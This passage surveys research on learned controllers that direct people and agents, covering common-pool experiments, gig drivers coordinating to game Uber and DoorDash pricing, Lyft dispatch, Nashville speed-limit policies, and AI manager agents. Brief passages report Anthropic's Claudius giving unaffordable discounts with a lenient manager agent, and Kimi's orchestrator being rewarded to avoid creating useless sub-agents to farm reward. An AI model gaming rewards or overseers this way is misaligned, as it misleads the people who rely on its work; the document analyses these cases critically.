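Suppose each player is offered 50. Two return nothing, one returns 14 and one returns 28. The 42 units returned grow to 58.8, so the pool shrinks by more than two-thirds in one round. To keep it full, the players must together return about 71% of what they receive, which leaves them an average profit of 14.3 each per round.

The obvious rules fail much as they did in the simulated network of resource pools. Under equal division, the pool usually collapses. Offering each player an amount proportional to what they last returned creates a poverty trap, because a player who returns nothing once is never offered anything again.

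The controller trained on simulated players that imitated people from 537 recorded games, and its reward was the players' total profit. Koster and colleagues then tested the controller and three hand-written rules on 160 new groups, 40 for each of the four. One of the hand-written rules, the mixed rule, was half equal and half proportional. Inequality here is the Gini index of the players' total profits.

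| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Games in which all four players were still active | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

(The paper gives the last 55% as a share of the games that lasted. But 65% of 40 games is 26, and 55% of 26 is not a whole number, so it is probably a share of all 40.)

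Koster and colleagues report that players earned about 150% more under the learned controller than under the proportional rule, the best of the three baselines. The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules does not count in their favor, because most groups under those rules earned very little.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the same study, describe how the controller did this. It was generous when the pool was full and strict when it was low. They confirmed this in simulation by feeding the controller false figures for the pool. When the figure was 90% too low, its offers were about as unequal as those of the proportional rule, and when the figure was too high, it divided the pool more equally. It also cut off players who returned too little, usually for one to five rounds, and then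 brought them back with a generous offer. Some players were excluded just after returning a sizeable amount, so not all exclusions were punishments.

From these observations, the researchers wrote a rule that people can read. It divides a share $w$ of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, where

$$w=\Big(\frac{R}{200}\Big)^{22}.$$

Because the exponent is high, the fraction of the pool that is divided equally falls quickly as the pool shrinks. At 200 units the whole pool is divided equally, at 190 about a third of it, and at 180 only a tenth. A player who returned nothing in the last round gets 50 units if the pool is full, 15.4 if it holds 190, 4.4 if it holds 180, and less than 0.1 if it holds 150. She can recover only if the others rebuild the pool, which means giving up some of their own profit. For example, to raise the pool from 150 to 190 in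 one round, three players who share it would have to return 90% of their offers.

In a second experiment, players earned more under both the readable rule and the original controller than under the proportional rule. Total profit did not differ reliably between the readable rule and the original controller, but the readable rule produced less inequality. Koster and colleagues then trained a new controller on 990 recorded games and compared it with the readable rule, with 80 groups playing under each. The new controller produced slightly higher profits and greater inequality than the readable rule.

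Players nevertheless rated the readable rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation than the neural network, and were more willing to play under it again. The instructions may explain part of this difference. Players under the readable rule read that it gives to everyone when the pool is large and favours those who return more when the pool is small, while players under the neural network read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The ratings therefore cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of its explanation. Each group also rated only the rule it had played under, so nobody compared the two directly.

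### Time to learn, and money at stake

Forty rounds may be too few for players to discover a rule's weaknesses. Koster and colleagues addressed this by having 40 groups play three games in a row, of at least 25 rounds each, under the new learned controller. Another 40 groups did the same under the proportional rule, with instructions that stated how much each player could keep without draining the pool. Profits rose from the first game to the third under the learned controller and fell under the proportional rule. If players had been learning to exploit the controller, its results should have worsened.

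That is the best evidence in these studies against easy exploitation, but some 80 rounds is still a short time, and players have an obvious way to try to exploit the controller, because it resumes offers to those it has excluded. Suppose the others keep the pool full, and a player who keeps her entire offer of 50 is excluded for $k$ rounds before receiving 50 again. If she does this repeatedly, she averages $50/(k+1)$ a round. That is 16.7 when $k=2$, more than the 14.3 she would earn by cooperating, but only 12.5 when $k=3$. The controller's exclusions typically lasted between one and five rounds, so a player would have to test it several times to find out whether cheating paid off, and each failed test would cost her money.

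Players also had little to gain from studying the rule. Those in the voting experiments could earn at most £8, and those in the network game received $11.79 on average for 26.5 minutes. Someone whose income depended on the rule would have far more reason to study it, or to pay for software that did.

The imitations share this gap. They were trained on data from people who played briefly, for small sums, under rules they had just learned, so a controller trained on the imitations rarely faced a determined cheat. Koster and colleagues found that the imitations closely matched people in the common-pool game, including under rules absent from the imitations' training data. But they chose their first imitations for accuracy and also for earning high profits under the hand-written rules and low profits under a random one. Some predictions also go far beyond the human data. In simulation, games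 under the learned controller lasted an average of 271 rounds, while no group of people played one game for more than about 40.

All five studies come from the same small research community, and Andrea Tacchetti, first author of *Deep mechanism design*, is an author of each. Replications by other groups, with other games and with players recruited outside online platforms, would show how well the results generalize.

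### Players who know that they are training the controller

None of these experiments gave players a reason to give up money now for a better rule later, as the buyer who refused a price of 8 did. The controllers were frozen during play, and retraining took place after the players had left. *HCMD-zero* came closest to continuous learning, because it used people's choices and votes to train the next version, but it recruited new groups for every iteration. In the voting experiments, Koster and colleagues used lists of earlier participants to keep people from taking part twice.

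A sacrifice would therefore have benefited only strangers. The incentives would have been different if the same people had returned for each iteration. The three poorer players could have contributed little under any rule that did not favour them, and the imitations would have learned that such people contribute only when well paid. The poorer players could also have voted against every rule that paid the head player well, even one that raised their own earnings. Balaguer and colleagues list strategic voting among the limitations of their method.

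These studies also did not test whether people act differently when they know their behaviour will train a controller. In an experiment to test this, the same groups could play under successive versions of a controller, with only half the groups told that their choices shape the next version. If the informed groups contributed less under the early versions and received better terms under the later ones, that would be direct evidence of manipulation. In a second comparison, the informed players' choices would shape a rule for other people. This would show whether they were acting for their own gain or trying to teach the controller what they consider fair.

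## Field observation: drivers, traffic and AI agents under algorithmic direction

Ride-hailing and delivery drivers may deal with the same platform for months, depend on it for income and share what they learn online. They have far more reason to study its rules than people paid a few pounds to play one game. But platforms seldom publish those rules, and some of the best-documented cases may not involve a trained controller. The table shows what outsiders know about how the operators of eight systems made their rules.

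| System | What it decides | How the operator made the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's surge pricing | Fares when drivers are scarce | Undisclosed |
| DoorDash's delivery offers | Pay for each order | Undisclosed; drivers inferred part of it |
| Dispatch at a large Asian ride-hailing platform | Which driver gets a request first | A points formula that drivers can read; the rest is undisclosed |
| Lyft's driver matching | Which driver gets which rider | Reinforcement learning that continues in use |
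| Speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville | The limit on each overhead sign | Reinforcement learning in simulation, with hand-written overrides |
| The 100-vehicle test on the same road | The speed of automated cars | Reinforcement learning |
| The manager agent in Anthropic's Project Vend | Goals and approvals for a shopkeeping agent | A language model following instructions |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | Which sub-agents do which parts of a task | Reinforcement learning, with the sub-agents held fixed |

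The evidence of manipulation comes from the first two systems, and nobody outside the company knows how much of either system is learned. The reports on systems trained by reinforcement learning measure performance and contain little about manipulation.

### Logging off until prices rise

Uber raises fares where riders outnumber drivers, and drivers get a share of the increase. Möhlmann, Henfridsson and Zalmanson interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from an online drivers' forum. According to the University of Warwick, which announced the study in 2017, they found drivers arranging to go offline together to create a shortage and push up fares. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week.

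Suppose 20 drivers are waiting near an airport, where a ride usually earns them $15. If they all log off for 20 minutes and the price rises by 60%, each earns $24. A driver who could have made $20 an hour gives up about $6.70 by waiting and gains $9 on the ride. A driver who stays online does even better because she gets the higher price without the wait, so the drivers have to trust each other to log off.

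In the theory of deceiving a learning leader, agents mislead the controller about what they want. These drivers only have to change the number of cars available, which is an input to the pricing rule, so their tactic would work even against a fixed formula.

Another driver's account comes closer to the theory. Many drivers disliked UberPOOL, a shared service that required detours to pick up extra passengers. This driver ignored UberPOOL requests for two or three days and then stopped receiving them, apparently for months. If the system had learned from the refusals, the driver had given up some work at first to get better offers later. But the driver would have seen the same result under a fixed rule that cuts off anyone who ignores a few requests.

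Interviews and forum posts are good evidence that drivers know these tactics and of why they use them, but they cannot show how common the tactics are. The drivers who post about gaming the system may be unusual, and "every week" is one person's claim. Posts also cannot show the effect on fares, since drivers would naturally log off at busy times, when prices might have risen anyway. Measuring the effect would take the platform's records of who was online each minute and a comparison with similar times when nobody coordinated. The researchers also found that most drivers used rival apps such as Lyft, so logging off from Uber may have cost them less than it seems.

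### Declining low offers together

In 2019, DoorDash delivery drivers Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver turned down an order, the platform offered it to another driver for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents. They asked drivers to decline orders that paid less than $7. A driver who declines usually raises the pay of whoever gets the order next, so the campaign depends on many drivers taking part.

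*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) works out when a driver earns more by joining. In its model, the platform follows a fixed rule rather than a learned one. One order arrives per minute, and the platform offers it to a random idle driver. After each refusal, the platform raises the pay by 25 cents and offers the order again at random, possibly to the same driver. Participants refuse offers below the threshold $\tau$, while everyone else accepts the first offer they get. Let $r$ be the starting pay, $n$ the number of orders per hour, $b$ the number of minutes a delivery takes and $N$ the number of drivers.

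If $N$ is no greater than $b$, drivers are scarce and never compete for an order. A participant who declines gets the same order back until it reaches the threshold, so joining raises hourly earnings by

$$\frac{n}{b}(\tau-r).$$

Sigg and colleagues use a starting pay of $4, a threshold of $7, 60 orders an hour and 30 minutes per delivery. Each driver then makes two deliveries an hour, and joining is worth $3 more per delivery, or $6 an hour. Each delivery costs the driver about $3.60 in fuel and maintenance, so joining raises the driver's net earnings from about 80 cents an hour to about $6.80.

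When there are more drivers than the orders need, participants lose work to the others. An order has to go to participants 13 times in a row before one of them accepts it at $7. If half the idle drivers are participants, that happens to about one order in 8,000, and if nine-tenths are, to about one in four. Non-participants take the rest, often at a price that participants' refusals have raised. Write $\alpha$ for the share of drivers who participate, $k$ for the cost of a delivery and $R$ for the raises that non-participants collect, averaged over all orders. Sigg and colleagues prove that joining still pays if

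$$\frac{N}{b} < \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(1-\frac{\alpha\,(r+R-k)}{(1-\alpha)(\tau-k)+\alpha\,(r-k)}\right).$$

With 80% of drivers participating and the same prices as before, the condition becomes $N/b < 3.4 - 4R$. A rough calculation from the model gives $R$ as about 0.35 with 45 drivers and 0.48 with 60. With 45 drivers, $N/b$ is 1.5, below the limit of about 2.0, so joining pays. With 60 drivers, $N/b$ is 2, above the limit of about 1.5, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The table gives approximate hourly earnings after costs.

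| Drivers | Participant | Non-participant | If nobody declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $6.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 45 | $4.00 | $3.10 | $0.53 |
| 60 | $2.70 | $3.10 | $0.40 |

With 60 drivers, everyone earns much more than without the campaign, but each participant would do better by leaving it while the others keep declining. Sigg and colleagues suggest that participants work in shifts. If the 48 participants split into two shifts, only 36 drivers would be working at any time.

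In the model, the platform keeps raising its offers whatever the drivers do, which gives them an important advantage. A real platform could cap the raises, recruit more drivers or send fewer orders to people who decline. One member of a #DeclineNow group told Sigg and colleagues that gig companies constantly bring in new people who don't know any better and accept low offers.

There is little data on how the campaign worked in practice. In an informal test that Sigg and colleagues cite, drivers who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before expenses, while drivers who declined low offers made $21.15. But choosing better offers raises a driver's pay even if refusals never change a price. More direct evidence comes from James Farrar, an activist for gig workers, who reported that the delivery company Deliveroo raised one offer from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes of refusals. Waiting that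 long for an extra £3.16 is worthwhile only if the driver had other work in the meantime.

Sigg and colleagues collected 30 cases in which workers or users coordinated around an algorithm. For example, Amazon delivery drivers hung phones in trees to get location-based offers, and a 2019 news report described Uber and Lyft drivers creating price surges at Reagan National Airport near Washington. The list shows that people find such tactics on many platforms, but it doesn't count failed attempts. Sigg and colleagues also expect groups to have less power over a fixed rule than over a learned one. Earlier work by Hardt and others found that even a small group could strongly influence a platform that relies on a predictive model, because the group supplies some of the model's training data.

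### Dispatch that rewards long hours

Platforms can also use their rules to change how drivers work. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2023), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied an unnamed leading Asian ride-hailing company. In the city they examined, drivers earned points for the hours they had worked over the past thirty days, with more points for hours when the platform wanted more drivers. The app showed drivers the formula, their score and their rank, and told them that a higher score would give them priority for nearby requests.

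All drivers faced the same fares, but those whose schedules the system favoured earned 8% more per hour. They received more requests, waited less between them and got riders who cancelled less often. Chen and colleagues checked whether favoured drivers chose better locations, were more selective about orders, drove faster or knew the routes better, and concluded that these differences did not explain the gap. Drivers chose their own schedules, though, so the 8% is an observational estimate.

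Priority allows the platform to fill an unpopular hour without paying more for it. Suppose a driver can earn 20 an hour on the platform but values an hour of her evening at 23, so she would normally stay at home. If working that hour keeps her in the favoured group, and this adds 8% to her pay for five other hours, she gains 8 and loses 3. The platform pays the same fare per ride but sends her some rides that would otherwise have gone to other drivers.

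To estimate what would happen without the priority system, Chen and colleagues built a model of riders, drivers and the platform. With fares unchanged, the model predicted that in the short run the platform's revenue would fall by 12% and the total benefit to all three groups by 7%. Drivers who switched to more flexible schedules would be 3.5% better off. When the platform could raise fares, the loss in total benefit shrank to 1.4%. Nobody actually removed the system, so these predictions depend on how well the model describes drivers' other options.

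Drivers can respond more easily to a points formula than to an opaque learned policy, because they can see which hours count. That visibility may also make the formula more effective at limiting them. Chen and colleagues mention press reports of harsher methods elsewhere, including a claim that DoorDash may stop sending requests to a worker who turns down a long trip. If that is right, #DeclineNow members who decline orders could lose future ones, an effect the model of the campaign does not include.

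### Matching drivers at Lyft

Lyft's matching system, described in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), is a controller that keeps learning while it directs people. Every few seconds, it pairs waiting riders with available drivers, choosing the set of matches with the highest total score. Each match's score includes the fare and the effect of moving the driver to a new place.

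To calculate that effect, the system estimates $V(s)$, the amount an average driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. When a driver takes a trip that pays $r$, lasts $t$ and ends in situation $s'$, the system updates its estimate by

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,\big[r+\gamma^{t}V(s')-V(s)\big],$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\gamma$ gives later earnings slightly less weight. Suppose a driver is somewhere worth $200. One ride pays $20 and ends where drivers can expect $185, and another pays $15 and ends where they can expect $205. Ignoring the discount and cancellations, the first ride is worth $5 more than staying put and the second $20 more, so the system prefers the second ride despite its lower fare.

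Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off for all drivers in each region over a month in 2021, because directing only half the drivers in a city would also have affected the other half. It chose the periods partly at random and reversed them from one week to the next, so that a Monday morning with the new system had a matching Monday morning without it. Most measures took two or three hours to settle after a switch, so the company needed periods of more than four hours and discarded data from around each change.

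With the new system, the share of requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the system everywhere.

The design is strong, but the report gives no margins of error or starting rates. A 13% fall could mean a drop from 10% of requests to 8.7%, or from 1% to 0.87%. Nearly all the report's authors were current or former Lyft employees at the time. They say drivers benefited but give no pay figures, although the system is meant to maximise drivers' long-term earnings.

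The experiment also could not show how drivers would adapt to the system over a year, because the rule changed every few hours. A single driver has little chance of shifting the estimates, which pool many drivers' experience, but a coordinated group might have more. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand was high and drivers were few, the system's estimate of a driver's value rose above the previous week's. Azagirre and colleagues present this as correct adaptation, which it is for a real shortage, but they do not report how the system would respond to a shortage that drivers had arranged.

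*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes another dispatch system that, like Lyft's, learns from live requests. Its developers tested it in simulation and in a large live trial, then deployed it fully in a major international market. They report a "non-trivial improvement" in their main measure.

### Speed limits and smoother traffic near Nashville

Two projects on Interstate 24 have put controllers trained by reinforcement learning among ordinary drivers. In one, described in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a speed-limit policy in a traffic simulator and installed it on 17 miles of road in March 2024. Each of 67 overhead signs has its own copy of the policy, which chooses a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour every 30 seconds, based on the speed and density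 of nearby traffic and the limit planned for the next sign ahead.

Hand-written rules restrict these choices. One prevents the limit from dropping by more than 10 miles per hour between consecutive signs, and others correct limits that differ too much from actual speeds or exceed the legal maximum. Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy operates up to 98% of the time without correction. That figure excludes signs with lower legal maximums and includes quiet hours, when the right limit is nearly always 70 miles per hour. Across all signs, the rules left the policy's choice unchanged 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. In the eastbound rush hour, they overrode about one decision in seven even at signs without lower legal maximums.

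The researchers compared the learned policy with the rule-based system it replaced, using camera data from 15 weekday mornings. When traffic ahead fell below 30 miles per hour, the learned policy had already posted a limit of 30 in 88.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the rule-based system. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. The rule-based system ran in the background during this test, so drivers responded only to the learned policy. The learned policy reacted to unexpected congestion in under a minute on average, while the rule-based system took a little over two minutes.

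The policy's success rate was 98% when measured with the same roadside radar that supplied its inputs, nearly ten points higher than when measured with the more detailed camera data. An operator who checked the policy using only its own sensors would have missed most of its failures.

The crash figures are much less certain. Zhang and colleagues compare the years before and after variable limits began in June 2023.

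| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When the signs were, or would have been, showing a reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in the crash rate, apparently by adding the 14% fall in the first row to the 12% rise in the second. The total in those two rows hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The limits may have prevented crashes that growing traffic would have caused. But the researchers had to reconstruct when the signs would have been active in the first year, and errors in that reconstruction could have put crashes in the wrong row. The learned policy ran for less than a third of the second year, so most of that year's data come from the older rule. The researchers call the results preliminary.

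The other project put 100 automated vehicles on the same interstate to smooth stop-and-go waves. These waves form when one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes a little harder. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb a wave, so the human drivers behind it also brake less. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the trained controllers and calls the test the largest of its kind as of 2023.

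*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that one automated car among 22 on a circular track cut fuel use by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fuel savings of over 15% in simulations with large traffic waves, using a controller designed for Interstate 24. Cars on a circular track stay in the same order, whereas motorway drivers change lanes to fill the gap that the automated car leaves.

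The project's general goal was to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the energy results rely heavily on models that calculate each vehicle's consumption from its movements. Any error in those models would carry over into the estimated savings, as would any difference in traffic between the test days and the comparison days.

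Neither project provides much evidence about manipulation. A commuter has almost nothing to gain by driving oddly today to change tomorrow's speed limit, and one car barely affects the average speed that the sensors record. Drivers can also ignore the signs. Zhang and colleagues expected many to do so and trained the policy on simulated traffic in which only 5% of drivers complied voluntarily.

### AI agents that manage other agents

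In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic tested an AI manager in a real business. A Claude model called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices and had often given customers discounts it could not afford. Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve spending. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic doubted that the manager had helped. The company also gave the shops newer models and better tools, so their improved finances are weak evidence of the manager's effect.

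Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its model to direct other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an orchestrator that divides a task among up to 100 sub-agents working in parallel, and reports that this can make some tasks up to 4.5 times faster. The sub-agents' weights stayed fixed while the orchestrator learned, which avoids the main difficulty of two-level training, that the directed agents change as the controller learns. Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator for using sub-agents in parallel, since otherwise it tended to do everything in sequence. It also rewarded the orchestrator when sub-agents finished their work, so that it would not create useless ones to collect the first reward.

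These systems test whether one model can divide and supervise work, but not incentives, because the sub-agents have no separate interests. A Kimi sub-agent keeps no earnings, has no rival employer and gains nothing by declining a task until the terms improve. Claudius could make poor decisions and press the manager to approve them, but it had no income of its own to protect. A closer parallel to the drivers would be a marketplace where different companies send agents to bid for work and keep what their agents earn. Those agents could log off together or hold out for a higher price, and their owners would have a reason to let them.

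## Inspection: making a learned controller's behaviour predictable

Drivers usually have to guess how a platform's rules work, but even a rule that everyone can read may have surprising results. Suppose a taxi company wants its 100 drivers spread evenly over a city. Every hour, it pays a bonus to drivers in whichever half of the city had fewer drivers the hour before. Initially, 60 are in the north and 40 in the south. If every driver follows the bonus, all 100 are in the south an hour later and all 100 in the north the hour after that, so one half of the city is always without taxis. If only a fifth of the drivers in the more crowded half move each hour, the split is never worse than 60 to 40. The outcome depends on how many drivers respond, which can't be learned from reading the rule.

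Predictability can mean that an overseer can foresee what the controller will do, that the governed agents can foresee it, or that anyone can foresee the outcome for the population. A controller can be predictable in one of these senses but not another. For example, engineers may understand a formula that drivers never see. Nobody can read the weights of the network that generates GemNet's menus, but the form of the menus ensures that bidders have no reason to lie.

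### Training a simple policy from the start

One approach is to train only policies that people can read. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, which Salesforce and Harvard researchers published in August 2021, did this in a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The controller is a federal government that pays each resident up to about $55 a day and can change the amount every 90 days. It governs 51 simulated governors, one for each state and Washington, D.C. Each governor picks one of ten levels of restrictions and can change it at most once every 28 days.

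The probability that governor $i$ picks level $j$ is

$$\pi_i(j) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\exp\Big(\sum_k o_{ik}W_{kj} + b_{ij}\Big).$$

The inputs $o_{ik}$ are figures such as infections, vaccinations and unemployment. Each input raises or lowers a level's score by a fixed weight $W_{kj}$, which is the same for every state. The term $b_{ij}$ is a state-specific bias towards that level, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one level's score is 1 higher than another's, the governor is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the higher-scoring level. The federal policy has a similar form.

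These weights are the policy itself, so there is no separate readable version that could differ from it. Reading them still takes some work, because the governors' policy has about 600 numbers, and they give only the odds of each choice.

The weights mostly match common sense. Strict levels become more likely as infections rise and less likely as vaccinations rise. But the weights also strongly favour looser restrictions simply because time has passed. The paper's formal list of inputs leaves out elapsed time, so someone who had only that list would have missed this effect. The simulation has a single variant of the virus, and vaccines always arrive on the same date, so elapsed time probably predicted the state of the pandemic well. That would no longer hold if a new variant appeared late. The researchers suggest that a practitioner could retrain the policy to rely less on time.

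The simulation was fitted to data from 2020 on deaths, unemployment and restrictions, and its predictions were compared with what happened up to April 2021. Given the restrictions that states actually imposed, it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment in 2021 but only 35% of the variation in deaths. The learned policies were stricter than the governments' policies early on and relaxed sooner. In the simulation, they led to fewer deaths, higher average unemployment and 4.7% more welfare at the federal level than the governments' actual decisions. Welfare is a weighted average of health and economic output, with the weights that best explain those decisions.

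Readable policies did not make the outcome easy to foresee. When the researchers quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy in the federal goal and retrained the policies, average federal payments rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. Because these payments cushion states against unemployment, they encourage governors to impose stricter rules.

The researchers also tested the policies against errors in the simulation. They made the effect of restrictions on transmission up to 15% stronger or weaker, and the effect on unemployment up to 50% stronger or weaker. The learned policies still outperformed the actual decisions in most combinations, but not in the most extreme ones. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policies, because they could react to the altered conditions while the governments' decisions were replayed unchanged. The tests also did not cover other kinds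 of error. For example, the simulation assumes that the effect of restrictions never fades as people tire of them, and that infections never cross state lines. A real operator would have to keep refitting the simulation and retraining the policy. After each update, an overseer could directly compare the old and new weights.

### Distilling a trained network

Researchers can also train a neural network and then look for a simple rule that behaves like it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* did this with the planner that divides overlapping resource pools, each centred on one individual, among neighbours.

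The researchers began with networks in which everyone has the same number of links. They set each of the planner's inputs to zero in turn and measured how much its allocations changed. Individuals' accumulated resources mattered most. They then took 40,000 pool states from the planner's own runs and described each allocation as a mixture of three simple ones: dividing the pool equally, dividing it in proportion to contributions, and giving it all to the individual at its centre. Finally, they sorted the pools into 14 groups by their members' average resources and averaged the mixtures within each group. They call the resulting lookup table M1.

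M1 leaves out the number of links, which matters in networks where a few individuals have many. For these networks, the researchers sorted another 50,000 states by resources and by how many links the individual at the centre has. The resulting table, M2, is longer, with 46 rows. The rows below come from both tables.

| Rule and pool | By contribution | Equally | To the individual at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
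| M1, average resources below 17 | 55% | 40% | 4% |
| M1, average 17 to 24 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| M2, 2 links, average 67 to 253 | 51% | 2% | 47% |
| M2, 3 links, average 68 to 266 | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| M2, 7–19 links, average 386 to 387 | 68% | 32% | 0% |

In a five-member pool under M1, someone who contributes nothing gets 8% of the pool if average resources are just below 17, and less than 1% if they are just above. The part that is split equally keeps poor members from dropping out of cooperation for good. M2 also protects individuals with few links by leaving much of a pool to the person at its centre, and it spreads resources more evenly around those with many links.

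The average difference between the share the planner gave each member and the share the table gave was 0.007 for M1 and 0.013 for M2. But the poorest 5% of pools account for about half of M1's total error. In those pools the average difference is 0.07, when an equal share would be 0.2. These are also the pools where a wrong share is most likely to push someone below the minimum needed to cooperate. An average over typical states is a poor guide to such cases, and the sample contains no states that the planner always avoided.

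The distilled rules lost little performance, and M2 did better than the original planner. M1 came close to the planner in 200-step trials on networks where everyone had the same number of links. All the rules then went through longer tests of 20,000 steps on new networks, where M1 did well only if everyone had the same number of links. The planner raised cooperation at first on two types of irregular network, but cooperation later fell and inequality rose. M2 kept cooperation high on all four types of network.

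This supports replacing the planner with M2, but gives little reason to trust M2 as a description of the planner. An overseer who left the planner in charge and used M2 to predict it would have expected lasting cooperation where the planner was about to fail. If the planner kept learning after release, the table would also go out of date, and the researchers would have to distil the planner again.

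The planner's resemblance to a mixture of simple rules is also less surprising than it seems, because the planner partly imitated three hand-written rules during the first half of training. One rule was equal, one was proportional, and the third shifted between the two as the pool filled, much like the readable rule of Koster and colleagues. Cooperation rose above 90% in seven of eight training runs that used all three rules, but in none of the runs that omitted the shifting rule or used no imitation. The researchers expected M1 to resemble the shifting rule, and they see M2's dependence on links as the new finding.

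### Searching for mechanisms written as code

A language model can write the rule as a short program instead of a neural network. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had a model propose a few lines of Python for the central part of an auction. A separate, human-written program repaired any proposal that broke a requirement such as truthfulness. A simulation then scored the repaired auction, and the model received some earlier proposals before writing the next one.

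The repair for a single-item auction shows how this guarantees truthfulness. The model's code picks a winner for each set of bids. The repair program holds the other bids fixed and lowers the winner's bid from the maximum in tiny steps until the code no longer picks her. The last bid at which she still won becomes her price, and if her actual bid was lower, nobody gets the item. Her own bid therefore cannot change her price, whatever code the model wrote.

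Their first problem was one that Myerson had already solved. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of a bidder's value and $f$ its density, the best auction sells to the bidder with the highest

$$v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

provided that this is not negative. For values spread evenly between 0 and 100 it equals $2v-100$, which gives the familiar minimum price of 50. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, started from code that always returned zero and reached Myerson's formula after about 200 attempts. Stronger models wrote it in one or two, apparently because they recognised the problem. When the researchers removed the sentence telling GPT-4o that it was an expert in mechanism design, it had to search as well. Rediscovering a famous formula is therefore weak evidence that these models can solve new problems.

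The other two problems are better tests. In one, four bidders compete for two identical items, and the aim is to return as much of their payments as possible without giving them a reason to lie or paying out more than comes in. In the other, the aim is to maximize a seller's revenue from two bidders whose values are correlated. All values lie between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues also trained a version of RegretNet on each problem and had the language model write code that imitated the trained network.

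| Problem | Hand-designed rule | Code | Code imitating the network | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money returned to bidders | 0.494 | 0.584 | 0.592 | 0.625 |
| Revenue, correlated values | 0.3857 | 0.3857 | 0.3857 | 0.3878 |

The bidders in the first row pay 0.8 on average, so the hand-designed rule returns about 62% of the money, the best code 74% and the network 78%. In the second row, the search found nothing better than a known auction. These are one-off auctions with at most four bidders, much simpler than a tax or a resource pool that lasts for many rounds.

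An imitation agrees with the network if the squared difference between their outputs on the same random bids is small. As with the lookup tables, a good average can hide large differences for rare bids. If bidders' values change, the auction remains truthful because the repair works for any bids in the permitted range, but it may earn less. If the operator reruns the search after release, the new code may be quite different, and someone would have to read it afresh.

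The code alone also doesn't determine what people pay. One program the model wrote has the same effect as a minimum price of 0.5. Liu and colleagues report that it still did better than an ordinary auction with that minimum, because the repair program gave it different prices. This is puzzling, since the repair depends only on who wins at each bid. Perhaps the two auctions handle ties differently. In the redistribution problem, the repair can reduce the amount the code appears to return to each bidder. An inspector therefore has to read the repair program too and run the two together.

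### What stress tests cover

Testing a controller under many conditions doesn't require a readable rule, and it is the only method here that measures outcomes directly. In the study that distilled the network planner, M2's results hardly changed with the capacity of the pools, their growth rate, the number of individuals or the randomness with which individuals copy successful neighbours. The original planner's results varied more.

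Such tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to try. If 50 random runs contain no collapse, the true rate of collapse could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. A thousand runs would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only for the population and settings that generated them. Testers also can't try every combination of settings, since ten settings with five values each give nearly ten million combinations. The pandemic study varied only two settings.

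The network study did not test the rules on individuals who plan ahead. But changing the agents can matter more than changing the environment, as it did when slightly more risk-averse taxpayers disrupted the AI Economist's taxes. Training agents to look for failures, as Zhao and colleagues did, is likely to find more failures than random sampling.

A readable rule helps testers choose what to test. Because the pandemic policy gives weight to elapsed time, testers could start a new wave of infections late in the simulation to see whether governors still relax. They could also test M1 on pools with average resources just above and below 17, the level at which it jumps.

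### Should the operator publish the rule?

An overseer can inspect a rule in confidence, but governed agents can take it into account when they plan only if they know it. They may also use that knowledge to get better treatment without doing what the operator wants. Research on this problem has mainly covered rules that classify people, such as those for approving loans. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) surveys this work and distinguishes gaming from genuine improvement. For example, a loan applicant who opens extra credit accounts to raise their credit score is gaming the rule, because this makes them no more likely to repay, whereas paying off old debts is an improvement because it does make them more likely to repay.

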